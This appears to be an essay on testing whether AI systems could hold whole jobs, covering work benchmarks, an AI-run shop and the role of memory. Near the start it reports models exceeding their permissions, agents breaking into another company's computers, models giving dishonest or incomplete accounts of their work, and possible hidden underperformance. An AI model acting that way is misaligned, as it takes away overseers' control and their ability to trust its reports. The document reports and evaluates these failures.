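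Whether to ask depends on how likely a mistake is and how much it would cost. If there is a 1% chance that a $10,000 invoice is fraudulent, paying it without asking costs $100 on average, far more than a few minutes of a manager's time. If there is a 10% chance that the manager would have preferred a different layout for a report, and changing it later costs $20, not asking costs $2 on average, so a good employee would go ahead. To choose well, a system has to know roughly how likely it is to be wrong.

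OpenAI ran into this problem with GPT-6.1 Astra. It had designed the model to handle more complex tasks with less human help and planned to release it in October 2026, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In late September it withheld the model. In some tests GPT-6.1 Astra had exceeded its permissions without checking back. It was also not always honest with users about what it had or had not done, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026).

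Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness" when a model meets an obstacle. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. A test that counted only how often a human had to help a stuck model might therefore have scored it above its predecessor.

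OpenAI had already built a test for the opposite fault, in which a model does more than it was permitted to do. After its agents broke into the computers of another AI company, Hugging Face, OpenAI began giving models difficult or impossible tasks and recording whether they went beyond the target they were allowed to work on. OpenAI reports that, without its product safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Impossible tasks are useful because a competent employee would report that the task can't be done. But the trouble with GPT-6.1 Astra came after GPT-6 Astra's perfect score, so testers need to repeat the check for each new version.

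Testers can include the same idea in the job test by planting some decisions that a competent new hire would refer to a manager and others that a new hire would settle alone. They then count how often the system acts without asking when it should have asked, and how often it asks when it didn't need to. In the invoice example, the careless system makes two errors of the first kind and the careful system makes no errors.

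People also have to know when to step in. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a study in which some users misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent. Others hesitated to give it instructions at all because they could not tell how far it would go, a problem the study called "prompt gambling".

False reports are a more serious problem for the test because they make the record of what happened unreliable. Suppose a person takes eight hours to do a day's work, and a manager can read a reliable summary of it in 20 minutes. If the summary might be false, the manager may have to spend hours checking the work itself, which is far more supervision than an honest new hire would need. Testers should therefore rely on logs of what the system did and never on its own account.

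OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that the two models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind, but were more likely to leave out obstacles they knew about when reporting their work. A model may also do worse work than it can without reporting it, and even a complete log of its actions might not reveal this.

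## How far current systems pass the job test

Nobody appears to have run the job test in full, with one system learning job after job as a new hire would. Researchers have instead given AI agents pieces of paid work and compared the results with professionals' work, and one start-up has let agents run small businesses. On four prominent benchmarks of this kind, the top published scores range from 16% to 74%.

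### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) comes closest to the job test because most of its projects are real commissions. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released it in October 2025. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) started from the 64 categories of work on the freelance site Upwork and dropped work that involved physical labour, teamwork or dealing with clients, and work whose results take a long time to judge. They then recruited 358 freelancers, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours through the site, and paid them about $41 for each sample of past work. After several rounds of review they kept 240 projects in 23 categories.

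Each project consists of a written brief, the files needed to do the work, and the product the professional made. In one project, the client wants a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. In another, the client supplies a recorded voiceover and wants a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects took more than 100 hours. The projects total over 6,000 hours of work worth $143,991.

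The agent gets the brief and the files and has to return a finished product. Three people compare it with the professional's product and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's product is at least as good as the professional's.

Mazeika and colleagues report that the judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than it sounds because almost every product failed. Two judges who each passed 3% of products at random would agree about 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's products become more complex.

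At launch the best agent, Manus, automated six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Those six were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the total value. Across all the agents, judges found poor quality in 45.6% of products, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. One agent delivered a video that ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The agents succeeded mostly at editing sound, making images, writing reports and programming interactive charts.

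Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard shows how the rate has risen since.

| Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus 1.0 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | about 38 |

Both organisations behind the benchmark now give Fable 5 a score of 15.8%, which is the better figure to use. Some reports give 16.1%, which corresponds to 35 successes out of 218 projects. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, evaluators had scored only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed all the missing projects, its rate would have been 14.6%. The difference between 15.8% and 16.1% is small compared with the effect of chance, which could move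 the result by four or five percentage points with only 240 projects.

The leaderboard has no score for later models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. These models do better than earlier ones on many other benchmarks, so the best system in December 2026 could probably score above 15.8%.

Part of the rise came from better harnesses. Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that the first agents had only an hour per project and little of the relevant software. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the three newest models get up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticises each product as a demanding client would, so that the first agent can revise it. The spending limit rose from $30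 a project to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5. Extra time and software can't explain the whole rise, because Claude Opus 4.5 had both and still scored below 4%. But it didn't have the critic, and the published scores don't separate the critic's contribution from the model's.

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human judges with an AI judge. The team adjusted it until it matched human judgements of four earlier models, then applied it to two new ones. The AI judge gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from human judges, and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, compared with 8.33%. One reason for the gap is that a judge has to open the files in the right software and inspect them. In an architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, which would have misled a judge who looked only at the picture and not at the crude, untextured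 3D model.

The RLI's automation rate differs from the share of jobs in the job test because the RLI is harder in two ways and easier in one. Unlike a new hire, an agent can't ask the client questions and gets no training in the work. Its work is also compared with one experienced professional's finished product, which a second freelancer given the same brief would not always match, so a competent person would probably score below 100%. The RLI is easier in that each project ends when the agent hands it over, while an employee has to keep performing for months.

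### Tasks that professionals write

Three other benchmarks use tasks that experts write for the purpose, and they cover more ordinary office work.

OpenAI's GDPval tests AI on tasks from 44 occupations in which people do much of the work on computers. The occupations come from the nine industries that contribute most to American output, and experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quotation for a customer from a price list and the relevant World Health Organization standards. In another, a government clerk has to answer a question about a pension plan by email. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and choose the better one or declare a tie. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of these comparisons and tied 14%, for a score of 74% under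 the usual method of adding wins and ties.

The data company Mercor wrote the APEX-Agents benchmark with investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. A typical task is to decide whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European law. The agent must find the relevant documents among files about another client and other countries' laws. Each task takes an expert about two hours, and an AI checks the answer against a list of required facts. *APEX-Agents* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash had the best score at launch, 24.0%. By February, Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 30%.

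Agents' Last Exam, a test built with the help of more than 250 industry experts, covers 55 fields of non-physical work. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) reports that, on average, agents fully completed fewer than 1% of the hardest group of tasks. The current public version has 122 tasks. According to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, these include laying out a circuit board, calculating legal fees from a billing register and finding out why an online payment service keeps failing. A program checks each result against a hidden answer. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest pass rate, at 45.9%, followed by Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5, both at 43.4%, and GPT-6 Astra at 42.6%.

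OpenAI reported 59.3% for Astra on the same benchmark but did not say what the figure measures. Snorkel AI publishes the share of tasks an agent completes and an average score that includes partial credit, which is 73.1% for Astra. OpenAI's figure matches neither, so it is not directly comparable with Snorkel AI's.

### Why the scores differ so much

| Benchmark | Work | Who judges | Best published score |
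|---|---|---|---|
| RLI | 240 freelance projects, mostly design, video, sound and 3D models | People, against a professional's product | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, summer 2026) |
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | Experts, against a professional's product | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law | An AI, against a list of required facts | 30% (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) |
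| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | 122 tasks in 55 fields | A program, against hidden answers | 45.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026) |

The length of the work doesn't explain the differences in performance. APEX-Agents tasks take people less than a third as long as GDPval tasks, but the models did much worse on them. Within the RLI, the Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as the human working time rose, so METR's time horizon, which assumes that longer tasks are harder, doesn't fit these projects. Current models take minutes to make some digital art that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe music, which a skilled musician does quickly.

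The type of product seems to matter more. GDPval mostly requires text and office documents, while the RLI mostly requires visual and audio work, at which the models are weaker. The RLI has this emphasis partly because Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that people could not easily assess in a web browser, including back-end web programming. AI is good at programming, so the RLI may understate how much freelance computer work agents can do. But it also leaves out tutoring, customer service and project management, and a score on design projects is weak evidence of how well agents can do those.

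Benchmarks also differ in what they count as success. GDPval counts a tie as a success, and without ties GPT-5.2 Pro's score falls from 74% to 60%. On Agents' Last Exam, Gemini 4 Carbon averages 77.4% with partial credit but has a pass rate of 45.9%. The average fairly describes how much of the work it got right, but the pass rate is closer to what an employer needs, because someone has to find and fix the errors in the other 54% of the products.

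Difficulty also depends on how the designers chose the tasks. Mercor's experts revised their tasks, partly with the help of language models, to make them harder for AI, and Brand and Burnham are unsure how far this made the tasks unlike normal work. Hard tasks are useful for comparing models, but a score on them does not estimate the share of a lawyer's tasks that a model can do. About 5% of GDPval's tasks are too easy for an agent with web access, because they involve predicting a period that is now over, such as the energy market in the first half of 2025, and the agent can look up what happened.

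The harness also affects scores. On MBABench 2.0, a test of building financial models in spreadsheets, Snorkel AI lists GPT-6 Astra at 15.8% in OpenAI's programming tool Codex and at 7.9% in ChatGPT. Brand and Burnham suspect that APEX-Agents understates what models can do because its harness makes them manage 79 tools, many of which only repackage software the models can already use.

### Finishing tasks and holding a job

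Brand and Burnham conclude that the RLI, GDPval and APEX-Agents measure something useful, but that even a perfect score would not show that a whole profession had been automated. In each benchmark, the agent receives one written request and returns one set of files. Workers usually go back and forth with colleagues and clients to find out what they want. They also have to know their firm's policies and strategy, which these tasks don't include. Brand and Burnham expect models that score highly to change jobs much as AI has changed programming, with people doing less of the work themselves and spending more time planning, delegating and checking.

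Scores on isolated tasks can't show whether a system could hold down a job. An agent that can do every task in isolation might also be good at asking questions, but finding out would require a test that gives it someone to ask.

Some newer benchmarks come closer to the job test. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* gives agents legal work without exact instructions, so they have to work out what the client needs and carry the matter through to a usable document. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score, 41.4%, compared with 26.5% for Claude Fable 5.2. Even long legal matters end, however, and *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) argues that tests that stop when the agent reaches its goal miss what matters in running a business, such as keeping track of hundreds of connected tasks, recovering from unexpected failures and learning from earlier events.

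### When an AI runs a shop

The start-up Andon Labs tests AI on real-world work, including running businesses with real money. Around mid-2025, it installed a vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office and put an AI agent in charge of the whole business (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). A second machine went to the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom, where reporters talked the agent into giving away its stock, including a PlayStation. Within a year Andon Labs had moved on to shops and cafés.

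Andon Labs opened a San Francisco shop, Andon Market, in April 2026. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* reports that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, obtained the permits and gave an agent called Luna a budget of $100,000. Luna uses Anthropic's Claude models. The shop had lost around $13,000 by the time of that report. By September, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which relays SFGate's reporting, the budget was down to $60,000 and sales were far below the cost of running the AI. The $40,000 fall does not exactly equal the loss, because some of the money went into stock that the shop could still sell. If Andon Labs paid the rent separately, five months of it would add $37,500.

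The poor choice of stock seems to have been the main problem. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprint from the *New York Times*, describes empty front windows, no price tags, four copies of a book about mushrooms and many candles. The SFGate reporter, who visited on a sunny weekday afternoon five months after the opening, found no other customers. The reporter had to order a drink from Luna by telephone, although a human clerk was at the counter, and Luna misheard the brand name "Olipop" as "lollipop".

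Luna also made mistakes as a manager. It repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photographs of the shop floor for a loose coaster and told the clerk, Felix Carson, to remove it. In August it decided to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written. However, Carson called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility when staff needed time off.

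Accounts of how much Luna did alone conflict, and only a full record of interventions could settle the matter. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post Luna wrote soon after the opening, says Luna made dozens of decisions a day about suppliers, prices, stock and staff, mostly without human input, and went to "the Board" when stuck. SFGate's reporter wrote that people still had to approve every decision. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, reports that people reviewed and carried out the dismissal, and that the trial showed such agents struggle to act without a prompt. Carson said it was "almost like I'm running the store" while an AI kept a checklist.

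The shop is the most realistic of these tests and the hardest to interpret. A person opening a first boutique on the same street might also have lost money in the first five months, and Andon Labs had no such person to compare Luna with. But the trial is good evidence that this system could not replace a shop manager, because Luna failed to do things most new managers would do, such as putting prices on the goods and letting the clerk sell a drink.

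### Solving open problems and failing at adverts

The same models are very good at mathematics. For more than a decade, the best result on gaps between primes was that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this bound to 240, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra helped reduce it to 186. Claude Fable 5, which completed about 38 of the RLI's 240 projects, scored 87.8% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath problems.

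One reason for the contrast is that a model can check a proof much more easily than an animation, because a proof is text and each step either follows or doesn't. Mazeika and colleagues found that many failures on the RLI happened because agents could not check their own work and correct it, especially in architecture, games and websites, where checking means looking at the product and trying it out. Mathematical problems are also fully specified, so the solver doesn't have to guess a client's taste.

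People also count the two kinds of success differently. They treat a solution to one famous open problem as a triumph even if the model first failed at fifty others. The automation rate includes every failure, and an employee who completed only one project in fifty would not keep the job for long. Part of the contrast would therefore remain even if models were equally good at both kinds of work.

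People can also be excellent at number theory and bad at 3D animation. Most mathematicians couldn't produce a professional advertisement tomorrow, but many could learn to in a year or two. The job test is supposed to show whether a machine could learn to as well. The RLI can't show this, because nobody trains the agents between projects.

### What labour statistics can show

Even if machines could do most jobs, employment figures might show little effect if the machines cost more than people. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can do three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings, and that robots or language models can do about 80% of all job tasks, weighted by working time. But robots are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of tasks. If their prices keep falling as they have in the past, that share will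 take 40 years to reach 10%.

The 80% figure counts tasks separately and includes those that a robot can do only in a controlled environment, so it does not measure performance on the job test. No single system comes close to doing 80% of jobs. The same research found that employment has fallen further over the past fifty years in the jobs most exposed to robots, so employment statistics do eventually reflect what machines can do.

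*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Monroe, 2026) describes a nationally representative survey of how people are adopting AI in their jobs. The survey can show which work people give to AI, but not whether the AI could have done the whole job without them.

Head counts can also stay the same while machines take over much of the work. Suppose 1,000 translators produce a million pages a year. AI then doubles each translator's output, prices fall, and customers order two million pages. There are still 1,000 translators, but the same output would require 2,000 without AI. Head counts can also fall without any change in what machines can do. In a recession, for example, employers might dismiss half the translators.

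Looking at output and employment together would be more informative. If firms sold more translations each year while employing almost no translators, and had no uncounted workers elsewhere correcting the results, this would be strong evidence that machines could do the job. It would be evidence of generality only if the same system produced this pattern in many different occupations.

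## Would perfect memory be enough?

A human manager who kept forgetting her own rules, as Luna forgot its lateness policy, would not last long in the job. Several prominent people in AI think forgetting is the main thing that keeps agents from doing whole jobs. If they are right, a system with perfect memory, meaning lossless storage and recall of everything it has encountered, might pass the job test.

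### Storing, retrieving and learning from experience

People use the word "memory" for at least three abilities. A bookkeeper stores something when she keeps a supplier's invoice from March. She retrieves it when the supplier bills the same delivery again in June and she remembers the first invoice. She learns from experience when, after the third duplicate, she starts checking every invoice from that supplier before paying it. An ordinary database stores records perfectly and retrieves whatever someone asks for, but it never starts checking for duplicates by itself.

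The essay *Continual Learning* makes the same distinction with the example of a home robot that can't remember which plants it watered last week. Better storage would fix that. Continual learning, which means gaining lasting new skills and knowledge from experience after training has ended, would also require the robot to change what it does, for instance by watering the fern less once its leaves turn yellow. The survey *From Storage to Experience* (2026) similarly separates tests of whether an agent recalls facts accurately after a long time from tests of whether it can draw general lessons from separate episodes.

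A language model stores what it learned from its training text in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and holds the current session in its context window. Dwarkesh Patel compares the two for Meta's Llama 3 70B in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. The weights have room for about 0.075 bits per token (a word or part of one) of training text, while the model's record of a session takes up 320 kilobytes per token, about 35 million times as much. The weights therefore hold an extremely compressed summary of the training text, while the context window holds a nearly perfect record of the current session.

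When the session ends, that record disappears without changing the model's weights. The post *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* likens this to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories. Developers work around it by storing information in a third place, files that the harness keeps between sessions.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of learning at work, covers both changes to weights and changes to files with one formula:

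(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

- θ is the model's weights.
- s is the saved state outside the weights, such as notes and stored procedures.
- e is the new experience, including any feedback.
- U is the rule that updates the system.
- θ′ and s′ are the weights and saved state afterwards.

A system with perfect memory could use the simplest possible U, which leaves the weights alone and adds e to s unchanged. Continual learning requires the system to do later tasks better and keep the useful abilities it already had. Keeping them is difficult when the weights change, because training on new material can overwrite old knowledge. Researchers have known about this problem, now called catastrophic forgetting, since 1989.

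### The case that memory is the missing piece

In December 2025 Sam Altman predicted that the next big breakthrough towards superhuman AI would come when systems gained "infinite, perfect memory", The Independent reported. He said OpenAI was working towards this for 2026. He told the podcast Big Technology that even the best personal assistant in the world can't read every email and document you have written, but that AI definitely will be able to.

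The strongest argument that memory matters for jobs is in Patel's *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). Patel had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to do small tasks for his podcast, such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He rated them five out of ten, which was often a better start than a new person would make, but the models never improved. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things about what he and the audience liked. A model could pick up his taste during a session, after he had rewritten a few of its paragraphs, but it lost this by the next session, and he still paid a person to do the transcripts.

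Patel asks readers to imagine saxophone lessons in which each student tries once, makes a mistake and goes home. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student, who has never touched a saxophone, reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. No student will play well, however good the notes become.

A system that forgets each session will fail the new-hire standard in any long trial, because it will keep asking the same questions. Patel thought that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, AI would have taken over less than a quarter of white-collar jobs, because systems that couldn't build up context couldn't work as real employees.

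One of Patel's examples supports Altman's call for lossless memory. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, replaces a long session with a summary. Patel found that the agent would then often undo an improvement they had worked hard on together, because the summary left out the reason for it, which a complete record would have kept.

Others agree that the gap is serious. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel's diagnosis, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more hopeful that a solution was near. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by reward, estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He wants agents that learn continuously from their own experience, and he considers catastrophic forgetting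 "totally curable".

Altman described a record of everything, but Patel wants a system that improves, and he doesn't think a record would be enough. He wrote in 2026 that people get better at a job by keeping the handful of insights that help, not by recalling every day of it perfectly. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he added that AIs won't do whole jobs as well as people if all they can do is write files to read in their next session.

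In 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. He now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, because he thinks AI will soon automate AI research, which will speed up everything else (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). His view of what current models lack hasn't changed. On 24 November, he said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, but couldn't be his video editor (Patel, 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*).

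### A table of every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that plays Turing's imitation game using only memory. Its programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and keep those in which the second speaker makes sense. When the judge types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that line and types the next one. When the judge replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines and types the fourth, and so on until the hour is up.

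The machine would do as well in the game as whichever person the programmers had in mind, and Block suggested his Aunt Bertha. But it does no thinking during the conversation, and Block (1995), in *The mind as the software of the brain*, wrote that it "has the intelligence of a juke-box". If it makes a joke, a programmer thought of that joke beforehand for that moment.

There are too many possible conversations to memorize. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^4 choices for each word, so a 500-word conversation has (10^4)^500, or 10^2000, possible sequences. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms.

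Most of those sequences are gibberish, but excluding the gibberish doesn't help much. Block discusses an estimate that counts only meaningful sentences. English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words. Suppose 10^15 of them are meaningful and an hour's conversation has a hundred sentences. That makes (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, conversations. Even if one atom could store a conversation, storing them all would take the atoms of 10^1420 universes. Block suggests restricting the game to Basic English, which has 850 words, but there are still about 10^1465 sequences of 500 Basic English words.

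The Harvard computer scientist Stuart Shieber calculated that a machine that only memorised could keep up the imitation game for a few seconds at most. In his blog post *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), he derived this limit from how much information space can hold and how fast information can travel.

A system with perfect memory would have far less to draw on than Block's machine, because it stores only what it has encountered, not everything that might come up. Someone who read 250 words a minute for sixteen hours a day over eighty years would read about 7 billion words. Llama 3 70B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and perfect recall of them would give it some 10^13 different stretches of 500 tokens. So almost any long exchange with a customer or colleague will at some point go beyond what the system has stored.

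None of this troubled Block, because he was attacking a definition. If intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible replies, then nothing unintelligent could have that capacity, even in an imaginary universe, and he had imagined an unintelligent machine that had it. His argument also counts against the job test if the test is meant to define intelligence. Block thought that programmers could in principle build a robot on the same plan, and it would pass because testers judge only the work. The argument doesn't undermine the job test as a way to assess machines that somebody might actually build. No one will ever submit a table of that size, so any real system that passes must produce its answers in some way that needs less storage.

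McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, questions whether the machine would be unintelligent. A program could generate the table automatically from a working computer model of a mind, and the table would then be a faster version of that model. He thinks Block should look at the table as a whole rather than at the simple lookup procedure. This seems a fair challenge to Block's verdict, but it doesn't make memory a more promising substitute for thinking, because something still has to work out the answers before the table can hold them.

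Block also considered a judge who asks the machine about the latest news, which it can't know if the programmers finished the table last year. He replied that a person can be intelligent without following current events, and that the programmers might imitate a Robinson Crusoe who had heard no news for twenty-five years. The reply works for intelligence, but not for the test of doing any job, because someone without current information could not do the accounts.

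### The bookkeeper and the new tax rule

A bookkeeper with perfect memory would remember every invoice she had handled in ten years, how she treated it, and every correction her manager made. Most invoices closely resemble earlier ones, so she would need little besides memory for most of the week.

Then the tax law changes. Firms used to deduct the full cost of meals, but from January they may deduct only half, unless the meal is part of staff training. In the first week she gets a bill for sandwiches from a morning when a software supplier showed the staff how to use a new program and then tried to sell them an upgrade.

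1. She has to see that the new rule changes what her records are worth. She remembers forty bills from the same caterer and that she deducted every one in full. All forty memories are accurate and all forty treatments were right at the time, but copying them now could be a mistake.

2. She has to find the past cases that still help. The best one may not involve food. Two years ago the firm applied for a training grant, and the grant office refused to pay for a day that had mostly been a sales event. She remembers this perfectly, along with 50,000 other things. She will think of it only if she sees that the question is now what counts as training.

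3. She has to decide whether the old case carries over. The grant office may have used a stricter definition than the tax authority does.

4. She has to settle the bill. She might deduct it in full, deduct half, split the morning in two or ask the accountant. The sensible choice depends on what is at stake, and would be different for a $40,000 conference than for $90 of sandwiches.

Perfect memory provides the information for each step, but the steps still have to be carried out. The sandwich bill resembles the forty earlier bills in caterer, price and menu, and the grant application in purpose. Someone has to judge which resemblance matters now that the new rule has changed the answer.

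She could also remember the tax authority's official guidance, which would make her work easier. But guidance covers types of case, and she would still have to decide which type this morning's case belonged to. She could write "purpose is what counts" in her notes for next time, but she would have reached that conclusion by thinking about the case.

Even in a job as orderly as bookkeeping, a record of past cases covers only a small part of what could happen. Suppose twenty yes-or-no facts about an invoice could affect its tax treatment. They can combine in 2^20 ways, about a million. A bookkeeper who has handled 5,000 invoices a year for ten years has seen at most 50,000 of these combinations, fewer than 5%. The common ones recur, so her record covers much more than 5% of the invoices in a normal week, but an employer also needs her to handle the rest.

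Case-based reasoning, an AI method, works much as she does. *Continual Learning Exam* describes a system that retrieves relevant past cases, adapts their solutions, evaluates the outcome and retains the new experience. Perfect memory handles the retaining and helps with retrieving once the relevant cases have been identified, but adapting and evaluating require different abilities.

A current language model would probably handle the sandwiches well if given the rule and the facts. It would do so by reasoning about a case that was new to it, an ability that a record can't replace.

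### People with extraordinary memories, and a man without one

Psychologists have studied people whose memory was far better or far worse than their other abilities.

Solomon Shereshevsky was a Russian journalist whose editor noticed that he never took notes. The psychologist Alexander Luria tested him over some thirty years and found no clear limit to what he could memorise. Shereshevsky could repeat lists of words or meaningless syllables that he had heard more than a decade before. But when Luria gave him a table of numbers whose rows ran 1 2 3 4, then 2 3 4 5, then 3 4 5 6 and so on, he memorised it picture by picture without noticing the pattern. He struggled with poetry and figures of speech because every word called up its own vivid image. After trying many jobs, he made his living by performing feats of memory on stage.

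The stronger claim on Patel's podcast is that such recall cripples people's grasp of abstractions and metaphors. One man's case can't establish that, especially since Shereshevsky also saw colours when he heard voices, and this blending of the senses may have caused both his memory and his difficulties. His case does show that a person can memorise an entire table without noticing an obvious pattern in it.

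In 2006 researchers in California described a woman, later identified as Jill Price, who could say what she had done on almost any date since her early teens. Price had been an ordinary student who struggled to memorize her lessons. Researchers have since found dozens of people like her. They recall their own lives much better than other people do, but they score about the same on many standard memory tests, and a 2013 study found them just as prone to false memories. Their memory is far from perfect in Altman's sense, so this evidence is weaker, but an enormous store of personal experience does not seem to have given them any general advantage.

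Henry Molaison had the opposite of perfect memory. In 1953, when he was 27, a surgeon removed parts of both his temporal lobes to treat severe epilepsy, and afterwards he could hardly form new memories of facts or events. His measured IQ was 104 before the operation and 112 about two years after it. He could hold a conversation, do crosswords and reason about whatever was in front of him. But he could not live alone, and relatives and later a nursing home looked after him until his death in 2008. For a time he had a sheltered job fixing cigarette lighters to cardboard display frames, but he could not say what the work was, even though he went there every weekday.

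He could still learn some skills. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror, which is awkward at first. He improved over three days, although each day he believed he had never tried it before. So remembering events and acquiring skills are partly separate abilities in people, and an AI system could have either without the other.

Molaison would have scored slightly above average on an intelligence test lasting one afternoon, but he would have failed a job test lasting ten weeks. Shereshevsky would have excelled at any test of recall, but he might still have struggled in a job that depended on seeing patterns. A person evidently needs both good reasoning and a functioning memory to hold an ordinary job. Machines' abilities may not be divided in the way that human abilities are, but these cases are a reason not to treat one ability as evidence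 of the other.

### Twenty points out of a hundred

The ten-domain score gives a rough idea of how much of human ability perfect memory would cover. Long-term storage and long-term retrieval are two of its ten equally weighted domains, so a system with perfect scores in both and zero in the rest would get 20 out of 100.

A score of 20 is probably too generous for perfect memory alone. Six of the ten points for retrieval are for fluency, and the fluency tests used by Hendrycks and colleagues include quickly thinking of several solutions to a practical problem, which takes more than remembering solutions. But a good memory also helps in other domains. A system that remembered everything in an encyclopaedia would do well on history and science. If we gave it every point for general knowledge and working memory as well, it would score 40. Even that overstates what recall can do, because one of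 the sample questions on common sense is whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread, and a system might have to work that out.

Perfect memory would also have left GPT-5 well short of 100. Raising its score for storage from 0 to 10 and for retrieval from 4 to 10 would have brought its total from 57 to 73. It lost the other 27 points on abilities such as seeing, hearing and working quickly.

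These sums don't measure how much memory matters to a job. Molaison might have lost only a tenth or a fifth of the points, but he still couldn't hold an ordinary job.

### What happened when researchers gave agents memory

Early tests of AI memory mostly checked whether a model could answer questions about old conversations. Since 2025, several teams have tested whether stored experience helps AI agents carry out tasks. *LongMemEval-V2* (2026), for example, tests whether memory can give an agent that works on websites an experienced colleague's knowledge of the sites' procedures and hidden faults.

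Mishra and Mishra (2026) tested perfect memory in *When Does Memory Help?*, using agents that worked in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. In one session, a user gave the agent a fact, such as the size of an agreed refund, and told it not to act yet. The agent needed that fact to succeed in a later session. An automatic check confirmed that the fact did not appear in the later session or in any of the agent's tools.

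Agents without memory completed none of the tasks that depended on earlier sessions, while agents with memory completed 55% to 100% of the simplest ones. Mishra and Mishra then made the tasks harder. Some required several remembered facts at once, and in others the user had changed the fact in a later session, so only the latest version was right. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across the three kinds of work for GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model.

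| Type of memory | Tasks that need several facts | Tasks with a revised fact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Complete transcripts of all earlier sessions | 60–100% | 95–100% |
| Search for similar passages | 30–100% | 35–70% |
| A summary rewritten after each session | 30–100% | 70–100% |
| A list of facts that new values overwrite | 40–80% | 75–100% |
| The list of facts plus the search | 80–100% | 50–80% |

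The complete transcripts are a small-scale version of perfect memory, since nothing is missing and everything is in order. They were the best protection against outdated facts. But in customer support, the agent failed 40% of the tasks that needed several facts, even though the transcripts contained all of them. It also cost up to 2.7 times as much per session as an agent with no memory.

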